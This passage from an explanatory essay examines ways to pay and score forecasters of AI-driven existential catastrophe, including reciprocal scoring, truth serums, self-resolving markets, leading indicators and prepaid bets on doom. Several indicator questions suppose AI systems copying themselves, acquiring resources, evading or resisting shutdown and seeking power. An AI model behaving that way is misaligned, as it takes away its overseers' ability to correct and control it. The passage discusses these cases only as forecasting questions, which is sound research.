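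If a forecaster believes the risk is 5% but expects the other team's median to be 1%, reciprocal scoring pays her to report 1%. She might resist because she also cares about being right. In a simple version of the model that Karger and colleagues use, she loses *a* times the squared distance from her own belief, and *b* times the squared distance from what she expects others to say. Her best report is then the weighted average

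(*a* × 5% + *b* × 1%)/(*a* + *b*).

If she cares equally about both, she reports 3%. If the organiser quadruples the prize, she reports 1.8%. Karger and colleagues argue that a larger prize encourages effort, and it does no harm in their model because each forecaster expects the others to be right on average. If she expects them to be wrong, a larger prize also moves her report further from her own opinion. To avoid this, they propose recruiting only people with strong records, so that she has no reason to think the others' forecasts are biased. But those records are mostly on ordinary questions, so she may reasonably trust these people about elections and still think they are wrong about extinction.

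Private information can cause a similar problem. A forecaster who finds an important article in a rarely read language may leave it out of her forecast because the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. They suggest discouraging collusion by keeping the teams anonymous or comparing each forecast with those of several teams. They also suggest discouraging laziness by requiring written contributions and giving prizes for good reasoning.

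### What the experiments found

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve within four weeks, on subjects including COVID-19, the weather and oil prices. They recruited members of the public online, and 1,284 remained after exclusions for reasons such as failed attention checks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy under a Brier score, another for coming close to a superforecaster panel's forecasts, and the third only by lottery.

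The two groups with accuracy prizes did almost equally well on the main measure, which compared each person's middle estimate with the outcome. Their median errors were 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations below the control group's average, while the control group's median error was 0.34 below it. The Brier group did slightly but significantly better on a second measure, which covered the full range of each person's estimates, with 0.61 against 0.51. The reciprocal scoring group spent about as long on the survey as the Brier group.

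This is good evidence that ordinary people will work as hard to match an expert panel as to match reality, but weaker evidence for the method in steps 1 to 4 above. Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting a separate panel of more skilled forecasters rather than a rival team like their own. The panel members also had a strong incentive to be honest, because they were competing for prizes under a Brier score. An organiser can't give a panel that incentive on a question about extinction.

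Reciprocal scoring can lead skilled forecasters to agree without making them accurate. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters each estimated how 13 US policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both studies also asked for forecasts that could later be checked, and those in the second study were much too low. The median forecast was 280,000 American deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, but there were nearly 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

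Karger and colleagues also asked the members of these teams whether they had reported their real beliefs. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they always had. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. The distortion was small, but these forecasters had little reason to think the other team held very different views.

### Reciprocal scoring in the XPT

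The XPT used a modified form of reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. According to Hadshar, forecasters gave their own probabilities and separately predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Someone who believed 5% could report 5% and still earn a reward for predicting that others would say 1%. This removed most of the pressure to conform, but forecasters received no reward for their own probabilities.

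The people who best predicted others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. The table compares the medians for each full group with those for its top fifth by reciprocal score.

| Event by 2100 | Group | Everyone | Best at predicting others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
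| AI extinction | AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

One explanation is that predicting other people takes the same skill as predicting events. If so, the lower figures deserve more weight. Hadshar cites some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores are also more accurate on short-range questions. But if general forecasting skill led people to expect less danger, the tournament's most accurate short-range forecasters should also have given lower risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear sign that they did.

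The other explanation is that superforecasters know each other's opinions. They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts, and that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other's. Someone who shares the community's low estimates can score well by assuming that others agree with her. Strong believers in AI risk did worse because they overestimated how worried other people were.

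The second explanation seems at least as likely, and the samples are too small to distinguish between them. The best fifth contained 16 superforecasters and five AI experts, so the experts' 0.24% is the median of five answers. Lowering an estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 12 on that basis would be unwise.

The XPT didn't use reciprocal scoring for its 2030 forecasts, so any reward for accuracy would depend on what happened. On the extinction question, a forecaster who cared only about that reward should have reported zero. Most superforecasters probably believed the risk was tiny, but the reward gave them no reason not to understate it.

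### Other ways to pay without an outcome

**Scoring against a crowd estimate.** The organiser can score each forecast against the average of everyone's forecasts, as if that average were the truth. If the average is 2%, a forecaster who said 5% has a squared error of 0.0009 and one who said 3% has 0.0001. The method encourages honesty if each forecaster considers the crowd's average more reliable than her own opinion and expects it to be close to what she believes. Lehmann reports an experiment by Atanasov and co-authors on low-probability events, in which such scores improved accuracy over no incentive and did about as well as the Brier score. This result is encouraging for forecasts of existential catastrophe, though researchers can check accuracy only on events that resolve.

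Rewarding forecasters for matching the crowd can discourage them from using knowledge that few others have. Lehmann describes a game in which two players earned points by giving the same label to a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx" rather than "Iberian lynx", because her partner is unlikely to know the species. Similarly, a biologist who knows of a dangerous new technique would gain nothing by raising her forecast of a pandemic if nobody else in the crowd had heard of it.

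Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. The organiser asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. She then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and also rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose she asks whether the risk of extinction within five years is above 1%, and 30% of forecasters answer yes. Those who answered yes predicted that 26% of forecasters would do so, and those who answered no predicted 18%. The method takes the geometric mean of all the predictions, which is about 20%. Each person who answered yes receives the natural logarithm of 30% divided by 20%, or about 0.4. No was a less common answer than predicted, so each person who gave it receives about −0.13.

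The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is above 1% will usually expect that view to be more common than sceptics expect, so she should expect "yes" to be a more common answer than the group predicts. This lets people in a minority be rewarded for answering honestly, which reciprocal scoring doesn't do.

The method has serious practical limits. Answers must be categories, so the organiser would have to ask participants to choose a range of probabilities instead of stating one. She also needs many participants because, as Lehmann notes, checking a prediction that one person in 16 will agree takes at least 16 answers. The theory assumes that everyone held the same beliefs before receiving private information. Participants can also sometimes earn as much by coordinating on a false answer as by answering honestly.

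Most experiments on the truth serum have not really tested it, because the researchers told people that honest answers would earn the most without explaining why. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method", and it often works. In one study, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, but said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. The hypothetical figure fell to 47% among people told that honest answers would earn the most. But that assurance is true only if everyone else is honest and the theory's assumptions hold, so organisers who use it may be misleading their forecasters.

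**Self-resolving markets.** *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that uses the last participant's forecast in place of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts before adding their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. If that probability is 5%, the market will have 20 forecasters on average.

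The organiser then treats the final forecast as the best available estimate and pays each earlier forecaster for how much their forecast improved on the one before it. Improvement is measured with a logarithmic score, averaged over the two possible outcomes using the final forecast's probabilities. Suppose the price is 1%, a forecaster raises it to 3%, and the market closes at 4%. If scores are multiplied by $1,000, the forecaster earns about $24. If the market had closed at 1%, the forecaster would have lost about $9.

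The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead. Without this rule, someone near the end might enter a misleading forecast to influence the person whose answer would determine her pay. An earlier forecaster has less chance of doing so because several people with their own information follow her. The design also pays nothing when everyone repeats the same number, since no forecast improves on the one before it.

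Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium in this market if participants are rational, start with the same beliefs and receive information that is independent given the true outcome. But forecasters of extinction mostly read the same few arguments and start with very different beliefs. A pessimist who expects sceptics to forecast last has an incentive to lower her forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues also warn that small probabilities of extreme outcomes may be hard to elicit, with potentially catastrophic consequences.

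Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and found the evidence for them sparse and weak. He doesn't yet recommend them for science, policy or business, largely because participants rarely understand how their answers affect their pay. Forecasts of existential catastrophe face a further problem that better explanations wouldn't solve. Most of these methods reward forecasters in some way for agreeing with others, and a whole group can be wrong. For example, a forecaster who correctly expected AI to win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad would have earned more under reciprocal scoring by reporting a low probability close to the superforecasters' median.

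Karger and colleagues (2022) suggest a more modest use for reciprocal scoring. They would pair every question that takes years to resolve with a question about other people's forecasts. Forecasters would get feedback within days, and the organisers could later check whether the people who predicted others well had also predicted events well. The organisers would trust the quick score only where it had reduced noise or bias, or had predicted real outcomes. This seems sensible for questions about wars, epidemics and AI progress, but if extinction happened, nobody would be left to make the check.

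### When to pay a flat fee

A flat fee gives a forecaster no reason to work hard, but also no reason to lie. Many people prefer to be honest when lying earns them nothing. Lehmann describes an experiment in which online workers each received a private signal and were paid according to how their reports of it compared with other people's. Over repeated rounds, they learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better. A group on fixed pay was more truthful.

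That experiment favoured the flat fee because the workers only had to report what they had seen. Forecasting takes research, and in the 2021 trial, people whose prizes came from a lottery were less accurate than those with a reason to be accurate. They also spent a median of 37 minutes on the survey, compared with 44 under reciprocal scoring. The choice therefore depends on whether the organiser is more worried that forecasters will make too little effort or that incentives will distort their forecasts.

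Reciprocal scoring is worth trying with a large group of forecasters who broadly trust each other's judgement, preferably with separate questions about what they believe and what they think others believe. A flat fee is better for a small panel of specialists who disagree. Six experts on engineered pandemics, for example, are too few for the truth serum, and paying them to match one another would hide the disagreement the organiser needs to see.

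Forecasters paid a flat fee still have reputations to protect, so the organiser should offer to publish their probabilities without names. She can encourage effort by paying for the hours worked and for a written argument that other experts will read. If she also offers prizes for accuracy, she should attach them to questions that will resolve while everyone can still collect, and pay them all on a fixed date.

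## Forecasting earlier events that bear on the outcome

A leading indicator is an event, observable before the catastrophe, that should change the catastrophe's probability if it happens. For example, someone forecasting catastrophe by the end of 2031 might ask whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system will copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control and run there for a month.

A good indicator resolves well before the catastrophe's deadline, and its result changes people's estimates of the catastrophe's probability. If the aim is to learn whose forecasts to trust, the two parties must also give the indicator different probabilities. If both give it 40%, the result may still change their estimates of the danger, but it can't show which of them forecasts better.

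### How an indicator must fit the forecast

A forecaster's present estimate of the catastrophe's probability must equal the average of the estimates she would hold with and without the indicator, weighted by the chance of each result. Suppose she puts the catastrophe at 5% and the indicator at 50%, and says she would raise her forecast to 20% if the indicator happened. Even if she would lower it to zero otherwise, the average is 10%, so her present forecast should be at least 10%.

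The condition also limits how likely a forecaster can think it is that her estimate will rise sharply. If her present estimate is *p*, the chance she gives to its later reaching *q* or more can't exceed *p*/*q*. Someone who puts the probability of the catastrophe at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that new evidence will raise her estimate to 1% or more.

In the following example, a pessimist and an optimist both satisfy the condition.

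| | Pessimist | Optimist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the indicator | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Catastrophe, present estimate | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 points |
| Catastrophe if the indicator occurs | 35% | 0.5% | 34.5 points |
| Catastrophe if it does not | 10% | 0.06% | 9.9 points |

If the indicator occurs, the evidence favours the pessimist's view of it by four to one, because she gave it four times the probability that the optimist did. The optimist's estimate of the catastrophe rises fivefold, but the gap between them widens from 19.9 percentage points to 34.5 because the pessimist's estimate rises by more points. If the indicator doesn't occur, the evidence favours the optimist by only 1.5 to one (90% against 60%), but the gap halves, mainly because the pessimist's estimate falls.

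A funder who trusted the two equally would start at about 10%. If the indicator occurred, she would give the pessimist 80% of the weight and the optimist 20%, and her estimate would rise to 28%. If it didn't, the weights would be 40% and 60%, and her estimate would fall to 4%. So an indicator can be very useful to a third party even when it widens the disagreement between the two sides.

### Looking for indicators that both sides accept

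In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find the evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes the project, which recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters from the XPT. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

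Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Pairs from opposite sides met by video to summarise each other's views and look for indicators. The project produced about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions meant to take ten minutes each to forecast and four meant to take about an hour each. Participants estimated the chance of each event and the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happened. The organisers then calculated the estimated chance of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

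The table gives medians for some of these questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't satisfy the consistency condition exactly. METR, formerly ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
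|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI catastrophe | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
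| International agreements enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | 5% | 9% / 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The METR question did more than any other in the study to bring the sides together. For example, a sceptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found the abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap. If it didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. Allowing for the chance of each result, the question should close their gap by about one percentage point, or 5%, which was its typical effect.

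Some members of the concerned group thought a positive finding would be good news, because it would show that evaluators could catch a dangerous system in time. Opinions about very fast economic growth were even more divided. Ten of the 22 participants said that a year of world growth above 15% by 2070 would make them more worried about AI catastrophe, eight said it would make them less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Neither event could settle the argument until the participants agreed on which side it would support.

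To compare the questions, the organisers in effect took the expected improvement in a forecaster's log score from learning the indicator's result and divided it by the expected improvement from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. The indicator in the worked example scores about 9% for the pessimist and 6% for the optimist. In the study, each person's best question scored a median of 5% among the concerned participants and 10% among the sceptics, but the best question varied from person to person. The question that did best for the sceptics as a group scored only about 1% for the median sceptic.

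That question asked whether superforecasters would become more worried. The concerned group's best question resolving by 2030 asked whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Each side would give most weight to its own experts, and the sceptics mostly said they would ignore the alignment researchers. The institute expected the answer to that question to widen the gap between a typical pair by about 10%. Indicators of this kind also rely on the judgement of other people, who will need evidence of their own.

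During the project, the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so their disagreement probably wasn't due to simple misunderstanding.

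Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause at least one of a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population, in the next thousand years. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Someone who expects it in 2450 has little reason to be reassured if nothing has gone wrong by 2030.

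Near-term indicators should work better for a five-year forecast. A pessimist who gives a catastrophe 20% by 2031 must expect dangerous abilities to appear soon, and a sceptic will usually think that unlikely. But most of the study's questions have been of little help so far because they can't resolve no until 2030, which is too late for such a forecast. The parties need questions that resolve in 2027 and 2028, and they should estimate the probabilities again, because the figures in the table date from the spring of 2023.

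The conditional estimates also depended on how long people thought about them. The organisers asked the METR question twice in almost the same words. The sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe after a positive finding was 0.25% in the ten-minute version and 1% in the longer one. The concerned group's probability for the finding itself was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the longer one. These differences are larger than many of the effects the study was meant to measure.

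### Building a tree of conditions

An expert may know of a warning sign that matters only if something else happens first. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to try to find such signs. The researchers asked each expert for the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, and then for an event with at least a 10% chance of happening that would change this estimate a lot. They could then ask what would matter next if that event happened, so the answers branched like a tree. If the first event has a 20% chance, and the second has a 15% chance once the first has happened, the chance of both is only 3%, so a simple list of likely events would probably leave out the second.

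The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and used their answers to write 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative these questions were and, for comparison, did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The table shows the leading questions from each set and their average value, as a share of the value of knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction.

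| Question | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.3% |
| AI systems shut many people out of normal life in some country, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.7% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.6% |
| Success in aligning AI systems far more capable than humans | Platforms | 0.3% |
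| An AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test, by imitating a human in conversation | Platforms | 0.3% |

The second question would resolve yes if, for example, AI systems froze assets affecting at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or kept at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms, a statistically significant difference. The platforms' questions are a weak comparison, since platforms don't choose questions for their relevance to extinction. Even the most informative 2030 question was less than 4% as informative as knowing whether extinction would occur.

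McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence of the same division as in the adversarial collaboration, with superforecasters preferring questions about concrete harm from AI and experts also valuing questions about alignment. The exact rankings are not very reliable, because there were only eight judges, all fairly sceptical, and they worked quickly. The method was also labour-intensive, and its designers now suggest writing only one or two questions per interview.

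Individual forecasters can do a smaller version of this. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests taking another person's model of the problem and filling in one's own probabilities. If the result is close to the forecaster's existing estimate, the two people disagree about the probabilities, and an indicator may be able to test one of them. If not, the other person's model probably leaves out something that matters to the forecaster's view. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) also invites the public to forecast extinction from AI and four of the most informative indicators, and to say how each indicator would change their extinction forecast.

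### The olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on a much clearer indicator than any of these. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes the bet, which was on whether an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold at it. Christiano put the probability at 8%. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more, and Christiano later treated his forecast as exactly 16%.

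They staked "epistemic credit" instead of money. The winner would earn the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two men had given to the actual result. Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16/8), or one bit, if there was a gold medal, and Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, if there wasn't. An observer who had trusted them equally would then trust the winner twice as much as the loser if Yudkowsky won, or 1.1 times as much if Christiano won. Christiano first recommended these weights, but moved them to a footnote after a reader objected, and agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little because neither man had thought carefully about the question.

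Christiano also wrote in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of AI that transforms the world by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities from 30% to 50%. He didn't think the result would be much evidence about the nature of intelligence or about whether progress is usually gradual. The two men had looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could make a surprising prediction, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world.

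In July 2025 OpenAI and Google announced that their experimental language models had each solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won the bit at stake. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that the Manifold market on the bet resolved yes and that Christiano confirmed the result.

The outcome of the bet depended partly on luck in which problems were set. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far harder than anything an AI had solved. Christiano had put only 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem, and neither company's model solved it. If one more of the six problems had been difficult, Christiano might have won the bet with the same AI systems.

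Even at face value, one bit is a small amount of evidence. An observer who initially gave Yudkowsky's general view a 1% chance and Christiano's 99% would need to see Yudkowsky win seven independent bets of this size before she favoured his view. Several bets on language models would not be independent.

A detailed scenario contains many more predictions than a single bet. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes AI progress step by step and has two endings. In 2026 they graded its early predictions about things like test scores and revenue, but they had nothing to grade the ending in which AI kills almost everyone against. If the early steps come late, that ending might only be delayed. Even if they come on time, a reader still needs a separate argument that powerful AI would want to kill people and would succeed.

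### Betting on protective policies

In one proposal for bets between people who disagree about AI risk, the pessimist bets that governments will adopt a protective policy, such as an American moratorium on new data centres or an agreement between the United States and China on the most advanced AI. She wins if the policy passes, in which case she expects to live longer and can use the money. Otherwise, she loses money she thinks she probably wouldn't have had long to enjoy. Anyone who thinks the policy is unlikely can take the other side, whatever they believe about AI.

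Her chance of surviving changes the price she should pay, by the same formula that describes how unequal payment changes a forecaster's report. Suppose she gives a moratorium a 5% chance of passing, and thinks she has a 50% chance of living to spend her winnings if it passes and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A dollar is then worth five times as much to her if the moratorium passes. She should pay up to 21 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it passes, even though she and the seller agree that it probably won't.

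Most pessimists are less pessimistic than this. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration gave an enforced pause a 5% chance. They put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 9% with a pause and about 22% without one. Their chance of survival would therefore be 91% with the pause and 78% without it, which makes money worth only about 1.2 times as much if the pause happens. For a ticket that pays $1 if it does, they should pay up to 5.8 cents, rather than the 5 cents implied by the 5% chance alone. The extra 0.8 cents would hardly cover the cost of tying up the money for years, and the true difference is smaller because they would spend most of their winnings long before 2100.

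The price would also be hard to interpret. Someone who pays 20 cents may be very afraid of AI, or may just think Congress is likely to act. The policy's passage might not be good news either, since governments might adopt it only after AI had done something alarming. A pessimist who wants to use her winnings to prevent a catastrophe may need them less if a strong policy has passed than if one has narrowly failed. Each dollar she bets also gives someone on the other side a small reason to oppose the policy, and she can't spend that dollar on supporting it.

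Policy bets seem most useful as insurance for someone with a very high estimate of the risk. Other people can learn little from these bets about whether the estimate is right.

### Whether success carries over to the final step

The main objection to all these methods is that, as with the XPT's questions on AI progress, a forecaster can be right about every indicator and still be wrong about whether AI would go on to destroy humanity.

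The funder in the worked example reached 28% by assuming that a party who was right about the indicator deserved more trust about everything. If she thinks being right about the indicator is no evidence of understanding the final step, she should keep trusting both parties equally on that step and average their new estimates of 35% and 0.5%, which gives about 18%. The indicator still raises her forecast well above her original 10%, because both parties had said in advance that it would make them more worried.

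She can reduce the problem by choosing indicators close to the disputed steps. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups' final estimates of AI catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%, a factor of 32. By this measure, most of the disagreement was about whether AI would kill billions of people, and less of it was about whether anyone would survive. An AI that resisted shutdown or deliberately killed a few hundred people would bear on the first question much more directly than one that won a mathematics medal.

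Such events are rare and people would rather prevent them, so usually the only result will be that none occurred. The final step will also remain untested whatever happens before it. But if both parties write down their conditional estimates now, others can at least check whether they change their minds as promised. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when their questions begin to resolve in 2030. If a forecaster said that a warning sign would multiply her estimate by ten, but changes nothing when she sees it, readers have good reason to distrust her original estimate.

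## Arranging a bet on the end of the world

In an ordinary bet on extinction, the pessimist pays if humanity survives, and nobody is left to pay her if it doesn't. Bostrom concluded in *Existential Risks* that "only a fool would bet on human extinction".

The optimist can solve this problem by paying first. In a prepaid bet, he gives the pessimist money immediately, and she repays a larger sum if the world still exists at the deadline. If she is right, she has had extra money to spend in the meantime.

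The idea predates the bets that made it known. The economist Garett Jones, in Econlib (2012), called it "uninsurance" because the pessimist collects a premium at the start and pays out only if things turn out well. In 2007, Yudkowsky had proposed a version for people who disagree about the date. Someone who expected the end in 2030 would pay a fixed sum every year until 2020 to someone who expected it in 2020. If the world still existed then, the second person would pay back twice as much each year until 2030. According to Maxwell, in *Less Wrong/2007 Articles/Summaries*, Yudkowsky later realised that this wouldn't work. People have since bet on simpler terms, with a single payment and a single repayment.

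### The break-even probability

Suppose the optimist pays *A* now and the pessimist owes *B* after *T* years, both in today's money. Let *r* be the real return, meaning the yearly return after inflation, that either of them could get elsewhere. Each therefore values $1 now as much as a certain (1 + *r*)^*T* dollars at the deadline. The optimist gives up *A*(1 + *r*)^*T* in those terms and receives *B* only if there is no catastrophe. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, he breaks even when

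(1 − *p*)*B* = *A*(1 + *r*)^*T*, and so *p* = 1 − (*A*/*B*)(1 + *r*)^*T*.

The pessimist and the optimist exchange the same sums, so they break even at the same probability of catastrophe. She expects to gain if she thinks the catastrophe is more likely than that, and he expects to gain if he thinks it is less likely.

| Real return elsewhere | $100 now, $200 after five years | 2017 bet: $100 now, $200 after almost 13 years |
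|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 45% | 35% |
| 5% | 36% | 6% |
| 10% | 19% | Below zero |
| 15% | About zero | Below zero |

When the result is below zero, the pessimist gains even if she is sure the world will survive, because she can earn more on the money than the bet costs her. The threshold is a return of 5.5% a year for the 2017 bet and about 15% for the five-year bet.

If two people who can both earn 5% a year agree to the five-year bet, an observer can infer that the pessimist's probability is above 36% and the optimist's is below it. The bet gives only these bounds, so the pessimist might believe 40% or 99%, and the optimist 30% or one in a million. To narrow down the pessimist's probability, someone would have to keep raising the repayment until she refused. If she would still accept $100 now and repay $400 in five years, her probability must be above 68%. Bettors seldom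 do this, since they stop at the first terms they both like.

Yudkowsky's bets show how much the bound depends on the terms. *Bets registry*, a list of wagers between readers of the website LessWrong, records that in 2008 he took $10 from a user called Unknown. He would owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built a superintelligent AI without trying to make it friendly and the world didn't end. Leaving interest aside, he would expect to gain only if he thought the chance of having to pay was below 1%. On the 2017 terms, a 6% chance of catastrophe could have been enough to make the bet worthwhile, though his beliefs may have been much the same both times.

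### Three bets and their terms

Besides the 2017 bet, two larger ones are open. All three repayments rise with inflation, and none is due yet.

| Bettors | Date | Paid at once | Due if the world survives | Deadline | Break-even at 2% | Break-even at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | January 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | Spring 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | 46% | 40% |
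| Caplan and Colbourn | April 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | 46% | 40% |

The first bet would take effect only if Yudkowsky received the $100 before February 2017, and Caplan (2017) sent it by PayPal. Yudkowsky also required the announcement to say that he strongly preferred the world not to end and was trying to exploit Caplan's unbroken record of winning public bets. This was presumably a joke, but people do bet for many reasons. Caplan saw the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still far more likely than doomsday.

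Vasco Grilo, the sceptical bettor who put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, wanted to raise money for animal welfare. He had given 78% of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to doubt the value of that work. He sent his €10,000 directly to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo €20,000, adjusted by the US consumer price index. Grilo plans to direct the money to The Humane League, an animal charity. At a 5% return, he would have broken even at a risk of 40%, about a million times his own estimate. An observer could therefore have inferred very little about his beliefs from his acceptance alone.

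Caplan (2026) announced the third bet in *Bet On It* on 21 April 2026. If Colbourn pays, Caplan will double his money in under four years instead of almost thirteen, a real return of nearly 21% a year. Caplan considers this a much better deal than the first bet, but says an AI pessimist should think the opposite, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected. He also notes that although Yudkowsky has many followers, nobody else had offered him the same bet in the nine years between the first bet and this one. That could mean that few of them believe the world is about to end, but they may also have been put off because the bet is an expensive loan.

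### When a loan is the better bet

iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* points out that a prepaid bet has the same payments as a loan with all the interest due at the end. Doubling the money in ten years, for example, is equivalent to an interest rate of 7.18% a year. Nobody has to repay an ordinary loan after the end of the world either. A pessimist who can borrow more cheaply than the rate implied by a bet should therefore take the loan, whatever probability she gives the catastrophe.

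Yudkowsky might have done better to take out a loan in 2017 than to bet with Caplan. At 6% interest, a $100 loan would have grown to a debt of about $213 by 2030. If inflation averaged 2%, the $200 owed to Caplan would have grown to about $258. An individual can't always borrow at 6% for 13 years without security, but the comparison shows why a pessimist might refuse a bet that looks generous.

Caplan thinks people who took their own predictions of doom seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claims to. This is a reasonable challenge to someone who sees a 90% chance of the end within five years, but a poor test of more moderate pessimism. Suppose a loan costs 8% a year after inflation, and the borrower discounts future money by 2% a year. A five-year loan is then worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 25%. Someone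 who says 10% is very worried by most people's standards, but she has no reason to take the loan. Even someone who says 60% has, by her own estimate, a 40% chance of having to repay it.

The pessimist may also have too little time to enjoy the money. A holiday next summer is worth its full price if the world ends in 2031, while a new kitchen that should last 20 years is worth much less. Let *u* be the share of the money's value that she gets if the catastrophe happens, and let *G* stand for *A*(1 + *r*)^*T*. If there is a catastrophe, the bet gains her *uG*, and if there isn't, it costs her *B* − *G*. She breaks even at

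*p* = (*B* − *G*)/(*B* − *G* + *uG*).

For the five-year bet at a 5% return, *G* is about $128. Her break-even probability is still 36% if she gets the money's full value before the end, but it rises to 53% if she gets half and 69% if she gets a quarter. An observer who uses the simpler formula will therefore underestimate how pessimistic she must be to accept for the money alone.

The same formula applies to the optimist, but *u* is now the value he would have got from the money if he had kept it and the catastrophe happened. If he would have left it in savings until the deadline, *u* is zero, because the catastrophe would make his savings useless. He then gains from the bet at any probability short of certainty, as long as the pessimist repays him and the bet earns more than his savings would. Caplan was therefore right that his side of the bet was mostly about interest rates. A sceptic's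 bet is better evidence of his beliefs if he would otherwise have spent the money.

According to iter.ca, a future so rich that nobody cares about debts is equivalent, for the bettor, to the end of the world, because money loses its value in both. Someone who expected AI to bring either ruin or unlimited wealth by 2031 could therefore accept a prepaid bet even if they thought ruin was unlikely.

### Allowing for default

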